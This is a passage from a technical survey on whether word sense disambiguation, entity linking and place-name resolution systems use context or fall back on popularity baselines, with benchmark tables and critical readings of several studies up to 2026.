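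Even on "interest", LEXAS fell below the baseline when its only clue was the verb that takes the word as its object, scoring 43.5%. A likely reason is that many sentences have no useful verb, and LEXAS breaks ties by copying the sense of a stored sentence chosen at random. This produces each sense in proportion to its frequency, which in this dataset is right about 35% of the time. When there is no evidence, always giving the most common sense is right more often.

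### From the contests to a unified test

From 1998, researchers compared systems in contests called Senseval, and later SemEval. Some used many sentences for each of a few chosen words. Others, called all-words tasks, required a sense for every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in running text, which was harder because most words had little training data. According to Navigli, systems that learned from labelled examples led the contests but levelled off at about 70 to 73%, depending on the setting.

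In 2017, Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli combined five all-words test sets from these contests into one benchmark of 7,253 items. The most-frequent-sense baseline scores 65.2% on it. Navigli puts all-words scores before modern neural encoders at 65 to 70%, so the better systems were at most about five points ahead of a rule that ignores context. That is about 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, or roughly what LEXAS had gained two decades earlier.

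Neural systems then beat the baseline by a wide margin. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) collected the published scores and regraded several systems on a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. Maru and colleagues had already corrected many labels in 2022 and dropped the words with only one sense, along with one of the five test sets. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed 363 suspicious items for Philippov and colleagues, who changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861.

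| System | Full benchmark, as published | 4,861 items, original labels | 4,861 items, corrected labels | Minority cases right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-sense baseline | 65.2% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 0% |
| BEM (2020) | 79.0% | 76.6% | 79.7% | 47% |
| ESCHER (2021) | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.4% | 52% |
| ConSeC (2021) | 83.2% | 81.8% | 84.9% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 76.2% | 82.7% | 55% |
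| GPT-5.5 | – | 85.4% | 95.6% | 89% |

The baseline drops from 65.2% to 58.9% under the original labels, probably in large part because words with a single sense are excluded. Every system automatically gets those words right, as in Gale and colleagues' sample.

The last column applies the previous section's headroom formula to the corrected labels. For the older contest systems, the same lower limit on minority-case accuracy was very low. A system that scored 70% on the full benchmark could have missed 86% of the minority cases.

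### Which gains reached the rare senses

Blevins and Zettlemoyer built BEM to handle rare senses. One network encodes the word in its sentence, another encodes the dictionary definition of each sense, and the system picks the sense whose definition matches best. Because even a sense that never occurs in the training data has a definition, BEM can choose it, whereas a baseline that counts training examples can't.

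BEM and its successors nevertheless learned from SemCor, where 73.7% of the labels are the word's first sense in WordNet. Philippov and colleagues suspected that many of these labels were wrong. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel all 226,036 labelled words in SemCor. Its labels differed from the human ones for 21.3% of the words, and the share of first senses fell to 68.1%. They then retrained BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC on the new labels and changed nothing else.

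On the full benchmark, with its original human labels, the three systems improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points. Across the three systems and two sets of test labels, accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on items whose correct answer is not the first sense, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on first-sense items. The total rose because of rare senses, whereas in the previous section's invented example it rose because of dominant cases. A reader who saw only the total would greatly underestimate the gain on rare senses.

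Philippov and colleagues conclude that SemCor's annotators defaulted to the first sense too often and that the systems learned to do the same. A language model wrote the new labels, which raises a concern about circularity. But people wrote the test labels before such models existed, and a second relabelling by Gemma, an open model from Google, gave almost the same pattern. Most of the team works at Glite, a dictionary company that has released a system trained on the new labels, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

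The biggest improvement came on 42D, a test that Maru and colleagues built from 42 subject areas, where BEM gained 23 points. According to Philippov and colleagues, the correct answer in 42D is never the word's first sense, so a first-sense baseline would score zero.

How a system uses its training examples also matters. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the CoarseWSD-20 dataset to study this with plenty of data and clearly distinct senses. The dataset covers twenty ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "Java", with senses taken from Wikipedia articles. Each word has on average 1,160 training sentences and 510 test sentences.

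Researchers compared two ways of using BERT, a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers based on its context. Fine-tuning adjusts the network until it labels the training sentences correctly. Feature extraction leaves the network unchanged, averages its numbers for a word over the training sentences for each sense, and assigns a new occurrence of the word to the sense with the nearest average. Feature extraction was less biased towards the common senses, and three training sentences per sense worked almost as well as many more.

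A plausible explanation is that an average doesn't depend on how many sentences went into it, so a sense with three examples gets the same weight as one with a thousand. Fine-tuning reduces the total number of training errors, and because most training sentences use a word's most frequent sense, favoring that sense reduces errors. The finding is encouraging about what the network has learned, but Loureiro and colleagues caution that real applications rarely have such good training data for every sense.

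### Language models on rare senses

General language models can do the task without special training if the prompt contains the sentence and the possible definitions. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them on Maru and colleagues' corrected version of the benchmark. The paper did report the most-frequent-sense baseline, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, failed to beat it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best, scoring 83.2% when the prompt included worked examples, about the same as ConSeC.

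GPT-4o scored 76.8% on 42D, where a rule that always picks the first sense scores zero. GPT-4o's score was lower than on the main benchmark, but ConSeC and ESCHER dropped further. So two systems with nearly the same overall score differed on rare senses, and the language model was the more robust of the two.

Results on hardEN, Maru and colleagues' other difficult set, are harder to interpret because it consists of the benchmark items that every supervised system in the original study got wrong. Most of the supervised systems scored zero on it because of this selection, while GPT-4o scored 45.6%. Meconi and colleagues found that ConSeC did better than GPT-4o on the remaining benchmark items. The comparison shows that the two kinds of system make different mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much better the language model is on hard words in general. A set of items that many systems miss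 will also tend to include wrongly labelled ones.

By mid-2026 the scores were much higher. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 language models, and the best three were GPT-5.5 at 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 at 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.9%. They report a baseline of 61.6%, so each of the three must get at least 86% of the minority cases right. For a reader who distrusts the latest corrections, Maru and colleagues' labels still give a lower limit of about 79%. A system that mostly gives popular answers is unlikely to score this high.

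However, the prompts listed the senses in WordNet's order, so a model could find the most popular answer by choosing the first option. To check for this, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the list for five strong models. The first option was then correct on only 25.2% of the items, down from 61.6%, but average accuracy fell by just 0.23 points. In earlier experiments by Meconi and colleagues, shuffling reduced the average score more noticeably. Llama-3.2-1B's score fell the most, which showed that part of its apparent knowledge of word meanings was a preference for the top of the list.

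Shuffling the senses can't remove a preference for common ones that a model learned in training, because the model can recognize the popular definition in any position. A better check for this preference is how often the model gives the popular answer. With the senses in WordNet's order, the strong models chose the first one on about 58% of the items, slightly less often than it was correct, so there is no sign here that they overused it.

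Navigli is more pessimistic and concludes that language models still tend to default to frequent meanings. Some of his evidence concerns older models. In one test, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one but kept the original senses as options. GPT-4's accuracy was about 56%, against about 70% on ordinary items. That suggests the model relied on what it knew about the word, although this knowledge includes more than how common each sense is. He also cites studies in which accuracy falls on rare senses, including work on FEWS, a dataset by Blevins, Joshi and Zettlemoyer that has few training examples per sense.

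His other evidence is harder to dismiss because it doesn't use a list of senses. On a translation benchmark built around ambiguous words, GPT-4 translated the word acceptably about 70% of the time, and about 60% in some languages. Errors were common where the word had one of its less usual meanings. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) similarly found that when explaining a word's meanings, all five models it analyzed, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek v3, mentioned prominent senses more often than rare ones.

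Leaving a rare meaning out of a short explanation is often sensible, so the definitions alone don't prove a fault. Still, choosing from a list is easier than noticing unprompted that a word has an unusual meaning, and Philippov and colleagues describe their scores as upper limits for models that work without the list. The strongest models of 2026 have largely stopped defaulting to the most frequent sense in the multiple-choice task, but that doesn't show whether they have done so in translation. Navigli recommends reporting results by the rarity of the sense, though his own survey gives no score for the baseline.

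### When people disagree about the right sense

All of these scores depend on each item having a correct answer, which is often doubtful for fine dictionary senses. One of the corrected items contains the phrase "the past week". WordNet has one sense of "week" for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on Sunday, and the benchmark's answer had been the Sunday sense.

Gale and colleagues had already noted in 1992 that people often disagree about word senses. They cited an experiment by Julia Jorgensen in which nine people sorted sentences containing common nouns into senses, with only 68% agreement. Their own baseline scored 75% on ambiguous words. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the words were different. But if people agree so little, a system's lead over the baseline may mean nothing.

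Gale and colleagues responded by making the task easier. They showed five judges pairs of sentences and asked only whether the word had the same sense in both. The judges matched the majority view 96.8% of the time. This is a useful result about human judgement, but the upper limit it sets is for a different task from the lower limit. People might not reach 96.8% when choosing from a list of senses.

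Annotators agreed even less often when they used WordNet's senses. Ng and Lee's students and SemCor's annotators labelled 5,317 of the same words, and chose the same sense for only 57% of them. The three lexicographers in Philippov and colleagues' review all agreed on just 35.5% of their 363 items. These were items where GPT-5.5's output had repeatedly contradicted the existing label, so the figure describes the hardest part of the benchmark.

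Researchers have often treated human agreement as the upper limit on a system's performance. Loureiro and colleagues quote estimates of 80% for fine senses and 90% for coarser ones, and today's models exceed both. This is possible because a system can agree with the best label more often than two people agree with each other. If two annotators each match the best label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on only 81% of the items.

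Errors in the labels can still change which system appears better. SANDWiCH, a supervised system from 2025, scored 86.6% on the 4,861 items with the original labels, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 85.4%. With the corrected labels, the same answers score 85.2% for SANDWiCH and 95.6% for GPT-5.5.

The corrections might favour language models, because the lexicographers saw only items on which several versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the old label. Every change therefore moved a label towards an answer that some model was likely to prefer. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that Claude Fable 5, released after the items were selected, gained 3.3 points from the same corrections. That makes a bias specific to GPT-5.5 less likely, though a bias shared by language models is still possible. The most-frequent-sense baseline gained only 0.3 points from this last round of corrections, so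 the disputed labels affect the comparison between systems far more than the baseline.

### Why the baseline is weaker for senses than for names

Fine distinctions also help explain why popularity baselines do worse on word senses than on names. When Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet senses that express practically the same concept and regraded the same answers, the baseline rose from 61.6% to 76.6%. In about two-fifths of the cases the baseline had originally missed, then, the correct sense differed only slightly in meaning from the most frequent one.

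Names seldom have this problem, because an annotator who knows the context will rarely hesitate between a singer and a basketball player who are both called Hank Williams. The baseline's 76.6% on ambiguous words with merged senses falls between the scores of Chang and colleagues' frequency rule on names, which were 72.1% in news and 88.5% on web pages. The comparison is loose, because the test sets differ and many of the names in the news data refer to only one entity.

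The baseline can be stronger on names than on words even when the names have far more candidates, because nearly all the uses of a name may refer to one candidate, as with Hank Williams. Ambiguous names in Chang and colleagues' data had 86 candidates on average, while a sample of 100 ambiguous words in Philippov and colleagues' study had between four and five WordNet senses each.

The counts are also better for names, because Wikipedia's links give researchers a very large number of labelled examples for free. The usual counts for word senses come from SemCor's 226,036 labels, which are spread over the whole vocabulary, and SemCor's annotators seem to have chosen the first sense too often.

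## Do entity linking systems use context or the popularity of names?

A high score in entity linking is weak evidence that a system uses context, because popularity baselines also score well. In 2018, Guo and Barbosa argued in *Robust Named Entity Disambiguation with Random Walks* that the field needed new benchmarks. Guo's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Towards an Accurate, Robust, and Scalable Named Entity Disambiguation System*, gives detailed scores for six earlier systems and for a rule that had learned only the prior, meaning how often a name refers to each entity. The rule beat most of the systems.

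### The prior against six systems

Guo used four public datasets, mainly of news articles. The names were already marked, so a system only had to pick the right entry for each. Guo also ran two simple rules. PRIOR is the popularity baseline, with counts from Wikipedia. CONTEXT ignores popularity and picks the candidate whose text is most similar to the text around the name. The table gives the accuracy of both rules, two of the earlier systems (AIDA and RI) and Guo's own two systems (WNED and L2R). The AIDA system is separate from the AIDA-CoNLL dataset.

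| | MSNBC | AQUAINT | ACE2004 | AIDA-CoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIOR | 86% | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| CONTEXT | 77% | 66% | 61% | 40% |
| AIDA | 77% | 53% | 77% | 78% |
| RI | 89% | 85% | 82% | 79% |
| WNED | 89% | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| L2R | 91% | 88% | 85% | 89% |

RI, the best of the six earlier systems, averages 83.8% over the four datasets, compared with 82.5% for PRIOR, the popularity baseline. Across all 24 pairings of an earlier system with a dataset, the system beats PRIOR in only six. On ACE2004, no system beats PRIOR, including Guo's own.

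Some of the systems leave names unanswered, and accuracy counts these as errors. F1 penalizes unanswered names less because it balances recall, the share of names a system gets right, against precision, the share of its answers that are right. Even by F1, the earlier systems win only eight of the 24 comparisons.

CONTEXT's low accuracy may explain why developers rely on the popularity prior. By matching words, CONTEXT links only 40% of the names in AIDA-CoNLL correctly, while always picking the most popular candidate gets 75% right.

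Guo says PRIOR succeeds because news articles usually give a name in full at least once, and full names are easy to resolve from counts alone. PRIOR also scored higher here than in earlier papers, which Guo attributes to Wikipedia's editors making the link counts more reliable through years of cleaning. A paper that copies its baseline score from an older paper may therefore be comparing its system with a weaker baseline than the one now available.

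### Datasets graded by the prior

A system that only ties with PRIOR may still use context, since it may get different items right. To test this, Guo graded each document's difficulty by PRIOR's accuracy on it. Guo built two new datasets with documents from each level of difficulty, one from Wikipedia and one from ClueWeb 2012, a large collection of web pages. The scores below are averages that give each level equal weight and leave out documents on which PRIOR's accuracy is below 30%. M&W is another of the six earlier systems.

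| | AIDA-CoNLL | Wikipedia | ClueWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIOR | 57% | 56% | 57% |
| CONTEXT | 39% | 59% | 42% |
| AIDA | 75% | 63% | 59% |
| M&W | 58% | 83% | 65% |
| RI | 74% | 75% | 68% |
| WNED | 79% | 84% | 77% |
| L2R | 85% | 85% | 78% |

The AIDA-CoNLL column is the most informative because the same dataset appears in the first table. When each level of difficulty gets equal weight, PRIOR falls from 75% to 57%, while RI falls only from 79% to 74%, so RI's lead grows from 4 points to 17. RI was therefore using context, but most of the benefit didn't show up in the ordinary average.

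The ClueWeb results are less encouraging. By the headroom formula, AIDA gets at least 42% of minority cases right on the graded news articles, but the lower limit on ClueWeb is only 5%. M&W's score drops from 83% on Wikipedia to 65% on ClueWeb. Guo observes that earlier trained systems tend to do best on the kind of data they were developed on. A system may therefore override popularity well in one kind of text and much less well in another.

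On ClueWeb the lower limit is 49% for L2R and 26% for RI, so Guo's L2R seems to have made real progress on minority cases. WNED, the simpler of Guo's two systems, follows random paths through a graph of related entities and records where they lead. It then ranks candidates higher if their paths resemble those of the other entities in the document. L2R learns from labelled examples how much weight to give this resemblance, the prior and two other clues.

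Popularity can still cause errors in WNED because, to save computing time, the system discards candidates with a low prior before it compares any in context. In a sentence about a coordinator for "the Florida Green Party", it discarded the Green Party of Florida at this stage and so chose the national party. Better use of context couldn't have corrected this error, because the right answer was no longer among the candidates.

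Guo's systems also did worse on KORE50, a set of 50 hand-written sentences with 148 names, designed to combine ambiguous names with uncommon entities. WNED had an F1 of 0.56 and L2R 0.50, compared with 0.69 for AIDA and 0.74 for another system, Babelfy. This may be because a single sentence contains few other entities for WNED and L2R to compare with. The set is small, but these results are a reason not to call a system robust based on one kind of hard test.

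### ShadowLink

Testing systems on whole documents mixes cases where a name refers to its most common meaning with cases where it refers to a less common one. Provatorova and colleagues separated these cases in ShadowLink. They say that one entity overshadows another if the two share a name and the first is more common. An overshadowed entity can be well known if it shares its name with something even better known, while an obscure entity with a unique name is not overshadowed.

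They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name could refer to. Some of the systems they planned to test had learned from Wikipedia's text, so they followed each article's references to pages outside Wikipedia. From those pages they extracted short passages containing the entity's full title and replaced the title with the shared name, so that "John Smith" and "Paul Smith" would both become "Smith".

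This method makes the correct answer easy to know, but it also produces sentences that nobody wrote. A journalist may have written "John Smith" because "Smith" alone would have been unclear.

The result was 904 groups of entities that share a name, with 2.6 entities per group on average. The dataset has four parts:

- Top contains passages about the entity in each group with the most incoming links from other Wikipedia pages.
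- Shadow contains passages about the less popular entities. The tests used one such entity per group.
- Neutral places each shared name in seven sentences that give no clue to its meaning, such as a remark that something "reminded me of" it.
- Tail contains 904 other entities with at most 56 incoming links each, most of which don't share their names with anything.

Provatorova and colleagues tested eight systems and told them where each name was. The table gives their F-scores.

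| System | Top | Shadow | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| TagMe 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| WAT | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| GENRE | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| REL | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| AGDISTIS/MAG | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia Spotlight | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| FOX | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Every system does worse on Shadow than on Top, and the best Shadow score is only 0.35. The drop is largest for REL, from 0.54 to 0.21.

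These systems have trouble with a rare entity mainly when something more popular has the same name. Tail's limit of 56 links is the median for Shadow entities, so every Tail entity is about as obscure as the less popular half of Shadow. REL still scores 0.91 on Tail, and GENRE scores 0.93. Some other systems score low on Tail mostly because they miss entities. For example, DBpedia Spotlight's Tail answers are right 97% of the time, but it finds only 11% of the entities.

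The Tail and Shadow sets contain different entities, though, which may differ in more than ambiguity. A better test would use the same entity twice, once under its full title and once under the name it shares with another entity. This would be easy with ShadowLink's method, because the original passages contain the full titles.

### How low are these scores?

Human judges did far better. Two annotators read 91 passages and chose between the Top and Shadow entities without seeing which was more popular. They could also say that the passage didn't settle the question, and at least one of them did so for 14 passages. On the rest, they did no worse on the less popular Shadow entities (average F-score 0.96) than on the Top entities (0.95).

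The gap between 0.96 and 0.35 exaggerates the difference between people and machines. The judges chose between two options, so they could have got half the answers right by guessing, while the systems could choose any entity in the knowledge base. The human scores also leave out passages without enough clues, about 15% of the human sample, but the systems' test includes such passages. A perfect reader who had to guess on those would score below 0.96 on the full set.

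A popularity baseline that is given the entities in each name group and ranks them by ShadowLink's own link counts would score 1.0 on Top and 0 on Shadow, or 0.5 on an equal mix. All eight systems average below 0.5. AIDA comes closest at about 0.46, followed by TagMe 2 at 0.43, and REL averages about 0.38.

The rule starts with a short list of candidates that the eight systems didn't have, so the comparison doesn't establish that they are all worse than ignoring the sentence. With the same list of two, a coin toss would also average 0.5, and it would beat every system on Shadow. The comparison does show that the systems often failed to find the right group of candidates or to choose correctly within it, but the totals can't separate these two failures.

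### Do the errors come from a default answer?

The neutral sentences, which contain no clues, provide a more direct check. If a system gives the same answer to a real passage as to a neutral sentence, the passage may have had no effect. Provatorova and colleagues compared these answers for four systems, treating the answer to the neutral sentence as the default. They concluded that most correct answers on Top match the default and that most errors on Shadow come from it. They wrote that the systems rely solely on priors and can't use local context.

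Their own error table supports only part of this. The shares below are calculated from it and leave out unanswered names.

| | AIDA | WAT | GENRE | REL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on Top that match the default | 31% | 66% | 37% | 60% |
| Errors on Shadow that match the default | 34% | 67% | 59% | 65% |
| Correct answers on Shadow that differ from the default | 85% | 83% | 92% | 63% |

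On Top, most correct answers from WAT and REL match the default, but most from AIDA and GENRE don't. The claim about Shadow errors holds for three systems but not for AIDA, because two-thirds of AIDA's errors differ from its answer to the neutral sentence. In those cases, the passage changed AIDA's answer, but not to the right one, so AIDA used the context poorly rather than ignoring it.

REL fits the researchers' description best. It gives its default answer on 57% of Top items and 59% of Shadow items, so how often it does so hardly depends on which entity the passage is about. AIDA gives its default answer on only 28% of Top items and 25% of Shadow items. It also has the best Shadow score, which fits the idea that relying too much on the default hurts performance.

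The table also shows that a system's default answer is often not the most popular entity in the group, a problem that Provatorova and colleagues don't discuss. They treat the default as the system's prior, which readers may take to mean the most popular entity. The default can't be the Top entity when a system gets a Top item right with an answer other than its default, or gets one wrong by giving its default. Together these cases make up 59% of Top items for GENRE, 48% for AIDA, 46% for REL and 28% for WAT.

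GENRE's default is usually not the entity with the most links. It might be an entity whose title exactly matches the shortened name, or one that is popular by some other measure. A system can therefore rely heavily on a default without following popularity as ShadowLink measures it. The neutral sentences are good evidence that some systems underuse context, but weaker evidence that they use popularity instead.

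### The same problem in document retrieval

Question-answering systems often begin by retrieving a document, and ambiguous names can lead them to the wrong one. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Abe Lincoln", the name of both a president and a trombonist. A retriever may find the president's page for a question about battles even if it can't identify the trombonist, so it also has to find the right page for "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?"

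Chen and colleagues used this principle to build AmbER, a collection of about 79,000 queries grouped into sets. The queries in each set are about entities that share a name, and each concerns a property that only one of those entities has in Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. The most popular entity in a set is the one whose Wikipedia page had the most views in October 2019.

The table shows how often each of four retrievers ranked the right page first for questions about people. TF-IDF matches words, and DPR compares learned numerical representations of the query and the page. BLINK and Bootleg are entity linkers, which look for the page about the entity named in the query. The last row gives the calculated result for a rule that always returns the most popular person with the name.

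| | Most popular person | Less popular people | All questions | Sets with every question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 13.1% | 1.1% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 31.7% | 6.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Popularity rule | 100% | 0% | about 45% | about 0% |

The popularity rule would beat three of the four retrievers overall, though it again has the advantage of knowing the candidates. The fourth retriever, Bootleg, beats the rule by 22 points. It also gets every question right in more than a third of the sets, which the rule can do only if a set has no question about a less popular person. Bootleg must therefore be using the question to choose between people, even though it is much better on the popular ones.

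The form of the query can matter more than the popularity of the entity. When the query is a fact-checking claim about a person, BLINK finds the right page 56% of the time and Bootleg 35%. On claims about other things, such as films and albums, Bootleg's score falls to 3.5%.

A gap between popular and unpopular entities also doesn't prove that a retriever has learned which entities are popular. TF-IDF has no information about popularity, yet it is almost four times as accurate on the most popular people. One possible reason is that famous people have longer pages, which contain more of the words in a question.

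Chen and colleagues also counted how often a page about a different entity with the same name ranked above the right page. On questions about less popular people, this happened 28.7% of the time for Bootleg and 27.0% for DPR. Bootleg failed on 40.9% of these questions and DPR on 92.1%, so most of Bootleg's failures involved confusing namesakes, but most of DPR's did not. A low score on unpopular entities may therefore have little to do with more popular namesakes.

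AmbER has its own limits. Page views change from month to month, and the queries come from templates and may use unlikely nicknames. One possible query asks which sport "The Big Cactus" (the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal) plays. These flaws probably affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between retrievers, because all the retrievers had the same queries.

### Attempts to fix it

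In 2022, *Focusing on Context is NICE* proposed a system to reduce overshadowing. NICE uses the type of entity suggested by the context, such as a person or a place, and resolves names iteratively while relying less on frequency. The paper reports the best results at the time on overshadowed entities and competitive results on frequent ones. The approach should help most when the candidates are of different types, such as a city and a television series. It should help less with two people called Michael Jordan, unless the types are fine enough to separate an athlete from a scientist.

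In a newer approach, one program lists candidates and a language model picks one. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, tested this on nine datasets, including Top, Shadow and Tail from ShadowLink. The model received the passage and a short description of each of 16 candidates, and could choose one or none.

They drew up the lists in three ways. The first used Wikipedia's search with only the name as the query. The second used BM25, a word-matching method that also used the surrounding words. The third used VERBALIZED, a neural network trained to match names in context with descriptions of entities. The table shows how often each list contained the right entry, and the F1 scores (out of 100) when GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the entry.

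| Source of the list | Right entry listed, Top | Right entry listed, Shadow | F1, Top | F1, Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 93.6% | 82.5% | 79.6 | 59.7 |
| BM25 | 92.6% | 84.0% | 86.8 | 74.8 |
| VERBALIZED | 89.6% | 95.4% | 84.8 | 83.8 |

With the VERBALIZED list, the gap between Top and Shadow nearly disappears. The two scores average 84, far above the 50 that a popularity rule would get if it knew the name group. Several other language models did about as well with this list. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 84.5 on Top and 84.0 on Shadow.

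These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2021, because choosing from 16 described candidates is easier than searching a whole knowledge base. ShadowLink has also been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of it in training. Without a language model, VERBALIZED scores 65.9 on Top and 66.3 on Shadow. It is about equally accurate on both but makes many errors on each, so a system without a popularity gap isn't necessarily good at reading context.

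With the same language model, the gap between Top and Shadow is 20 points using Wikipedia search, 12 using BM25 and one using VERBALIZED. Part of the reason is that the lists from Wikipedia search and BM25 leave out the right entry more often for Shadow entities, and the model can't choose an entry that isn't listed. Dividing the F1 scores by the share of items whose list includes the right entry gives a rough idea of how well the model chooses when it can. With BM25, this comes to about 94% on Top and 89% on Shadow, so more than half of the 12-point gap arises before the model chooses.

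The model's own choices still contribute to the gap. Polat and colleagues looked at 30 cases from a news dataset in which the three methods gave different results. In several reports of football matches, GPT-5.4-mini linked "England" to the country instead of the national team, even though the team was on the list. Polat and colleagues attribute this to the model's preference for the popular meaning. That is plausible, but they looked only at cases where the methods disagreed, and the country is arguably a reasonable answer because the two entries are closely related, as many fine word senses are.

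The option to choose none of the candidates is useful because a popularity rule always picks one, even when the right entry is missing. The models are only moderately good at recognizing such cases. With BM25 across all nine datasets, GPT-5.4-mini recognized about 45% of them and generally chose a wrong entry in the rest.

### Rare entities without a list of candidates

Rarity matters more when the system has to find the names itself and produce the title of each entry. Boscariol, Bulla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents*, using MHERCL, a set of 928 sentences from nineteenth-century English music periodicals. They asked language models to find the names in each sentence and give the exact Wikipedia title for each name, and compared the models with ReLiK, a specialized entity linker.

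| System | Entities found (recall) | Answers that were right (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 60.3% | 47.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 48.6% | 53.2% |
| ReLiK | 45.7% | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.1% | 34.9% | 37.3% |

The two larger language models found more of the entities than ReLiK but gave many more wrong answers, so their F1 was slightly lower. All these models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

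Boscariol and colleagues measured an entity's popularity by the number of facts about it in Wikidata. Among the least popular entities, those with at most 20 facts, ReLiK found only about 15%, and even the larger language models found fewer than 30%. The choice of measure matters because different measures pick out largely different entities as rare, as Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) found in *Think Before You Link*.

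This seems to conflict with ShadowLink, where REL and GENRE recognized more than 90% of the Tail entities. But ShadowLink gave the systems marked names from clean web pages. In MHERCL, the systems had to find the names themselves, and scanning errors had corrupted some of them. No system linked "Mr. Mocre" to the poet Thomas Moore. Rare entities with unique names are easy to link when a system can look up a clean name, but hard when it has to rely on memorized information.

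Some of the errors resemble overshadowing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B both linked "Teatro Santo Augustino in Genoa" to the Teatro Carlo Felice, a more famous theatre in the same city. The two theatres don't share a name, so the error falls outside ShadowLink's definition of overshadowing, and a popularity baseline that looked up the name could not have made it. The models seem to have replaced an unfamiliar entity with a famous one of the same kind. Boscariol and colleagues ran no popularity baseline, so it is unknown how much of the total score could be explained by frequency.

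### Popularity rules on Japanese government documents

*CADEL* (Higashiyama, Ideuchi and Utiyama, 2026) tests popularity rules on a new dataset of the same name. The dataset consists of 160 articles from Japanese government websites, with names linked by hand to Wikidata. For 5,058 of the names, Wikidata has an entry for the exact thing named.

The researchers looked up each name in Wikidata, kept the entries with exactly the same name, and tried three ways of choosing among them. Choosing at random was right for 55.5% of the names. Choosing the entry with the lowest Wikidata number, on the assumption that important things tend to get entries earlier, was right for 69.3%, or 71.6% when the lookup included alternative names. Choosing the entry whose Japanese Wikipedia page had the most incoming links did best, with 73.3%, or 75.5% with alternative names.

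Higashiyama and colleagues conclude that about three-quarters of these names are easy, probably because government documents use official names. They call the remaining 1,240 or so a substantial number of non-trivial cases.

Most of those cases are hard because the lookup misses the right entry, which has little to do with choosing between namesakes. Even with alternative names, the lookup found the right entry for only 79.5% of the names. The link rule got 75.5% of the names right, so it chose the right entry about 95% of the time when that entry was on the list. About 1,040 of the rule's errors occurred because the lookup never found the right entry, and only about 200 because the rule chose a more popular entry instead.

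A system could therefore beat the popularity rule by a wide margin on CADEL just by recognizing more abbreviations and spelling variants. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the system uses context better. Testing that requires looking at the 200 or so names for which the rule had the right entry among its candidates but didn't choose it, and the published results don't include separate scores for them.

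Higashiyama and colleagues cite a later comparison in which the best system got 62.4% right on CADEL's test set. The popularity rule scored higher, at 75.5%, but on a different test. When choosing the test set, the researchers favoured articles on which the rule based on Wikidata numbers had often failed. The later comparison also includes names for which Wikidata has only a related entry, such as an organization's predecessor, and the link rule was right on only 11% of those. Someone would have to run the popularity rule on the same test set to find out whether the later systems beat it.

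## How far does choosing the most populous place go in resolving place names?

Choosing the most populous place with a given name works well in news about famous places and badly in texts about small ones. *How can voting mechanisms improve the robustness and generalizability of toponym disambiguation?* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tests this rule on twelve datasets. The rule placed 84% of the names within 161 km of the correct location in one dataset and 22% in another.

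Toponym resolution is the task of matching a place name in a text to its coordinates or to its entry in a gazetteer, a database of places. It is a form of entity linking in which the answer is a point on a map, so a wrong answer can be close to the right one. Most researchers use GeoNames, a crowd-sourced gazetteer with more than 12 million places. Its entries can include coordinates, alternative names, type of place, population, state and country. In *A Coherent Unsupervised Model for Toponym Resolution*, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2018) report that GeoNames has 97 entries for "Paris".

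The population heuristic looks up a name and returns the entry with the most inhabitants. Unlike the link counts used for other names, it needs no labelled text. But population only approximates how often people write about a place. A small town can be famous, and rivers, mountains and streets have no population.

### One name, four counties

*Improving Toponym Resolution with Better Candidate Generation, Transformer-based Reranking, and Two-Stage Resolution* (Zhang and Bethard, 2023) quotes a report in which the Minnesota State Patrol warns of flooding in "Becker, Clay, and Douglas". GeoNames has several places called Clay County.

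| Candidate | Inhabitants |
|---|---|
| Clay County, Missouri | 221,939 |
| Clay County, Florida | 190,865 |
| Clay County, Minnesota | 58,999 |
| Clay County, Indiana | 26,890 |

The heuristic picks Missouri, while a reader who notices the word "Minnesota" picks the third entry. Suppose a collection mentions Clay County ten times, seven times meaning the one in Missouri and three times the one in Minnesota, about 860 km away. The heuristic answers "Missouri" every time, and researchers can score it in four ways:

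- Accuracy, which here counts only the exact entry as right, is 70%.
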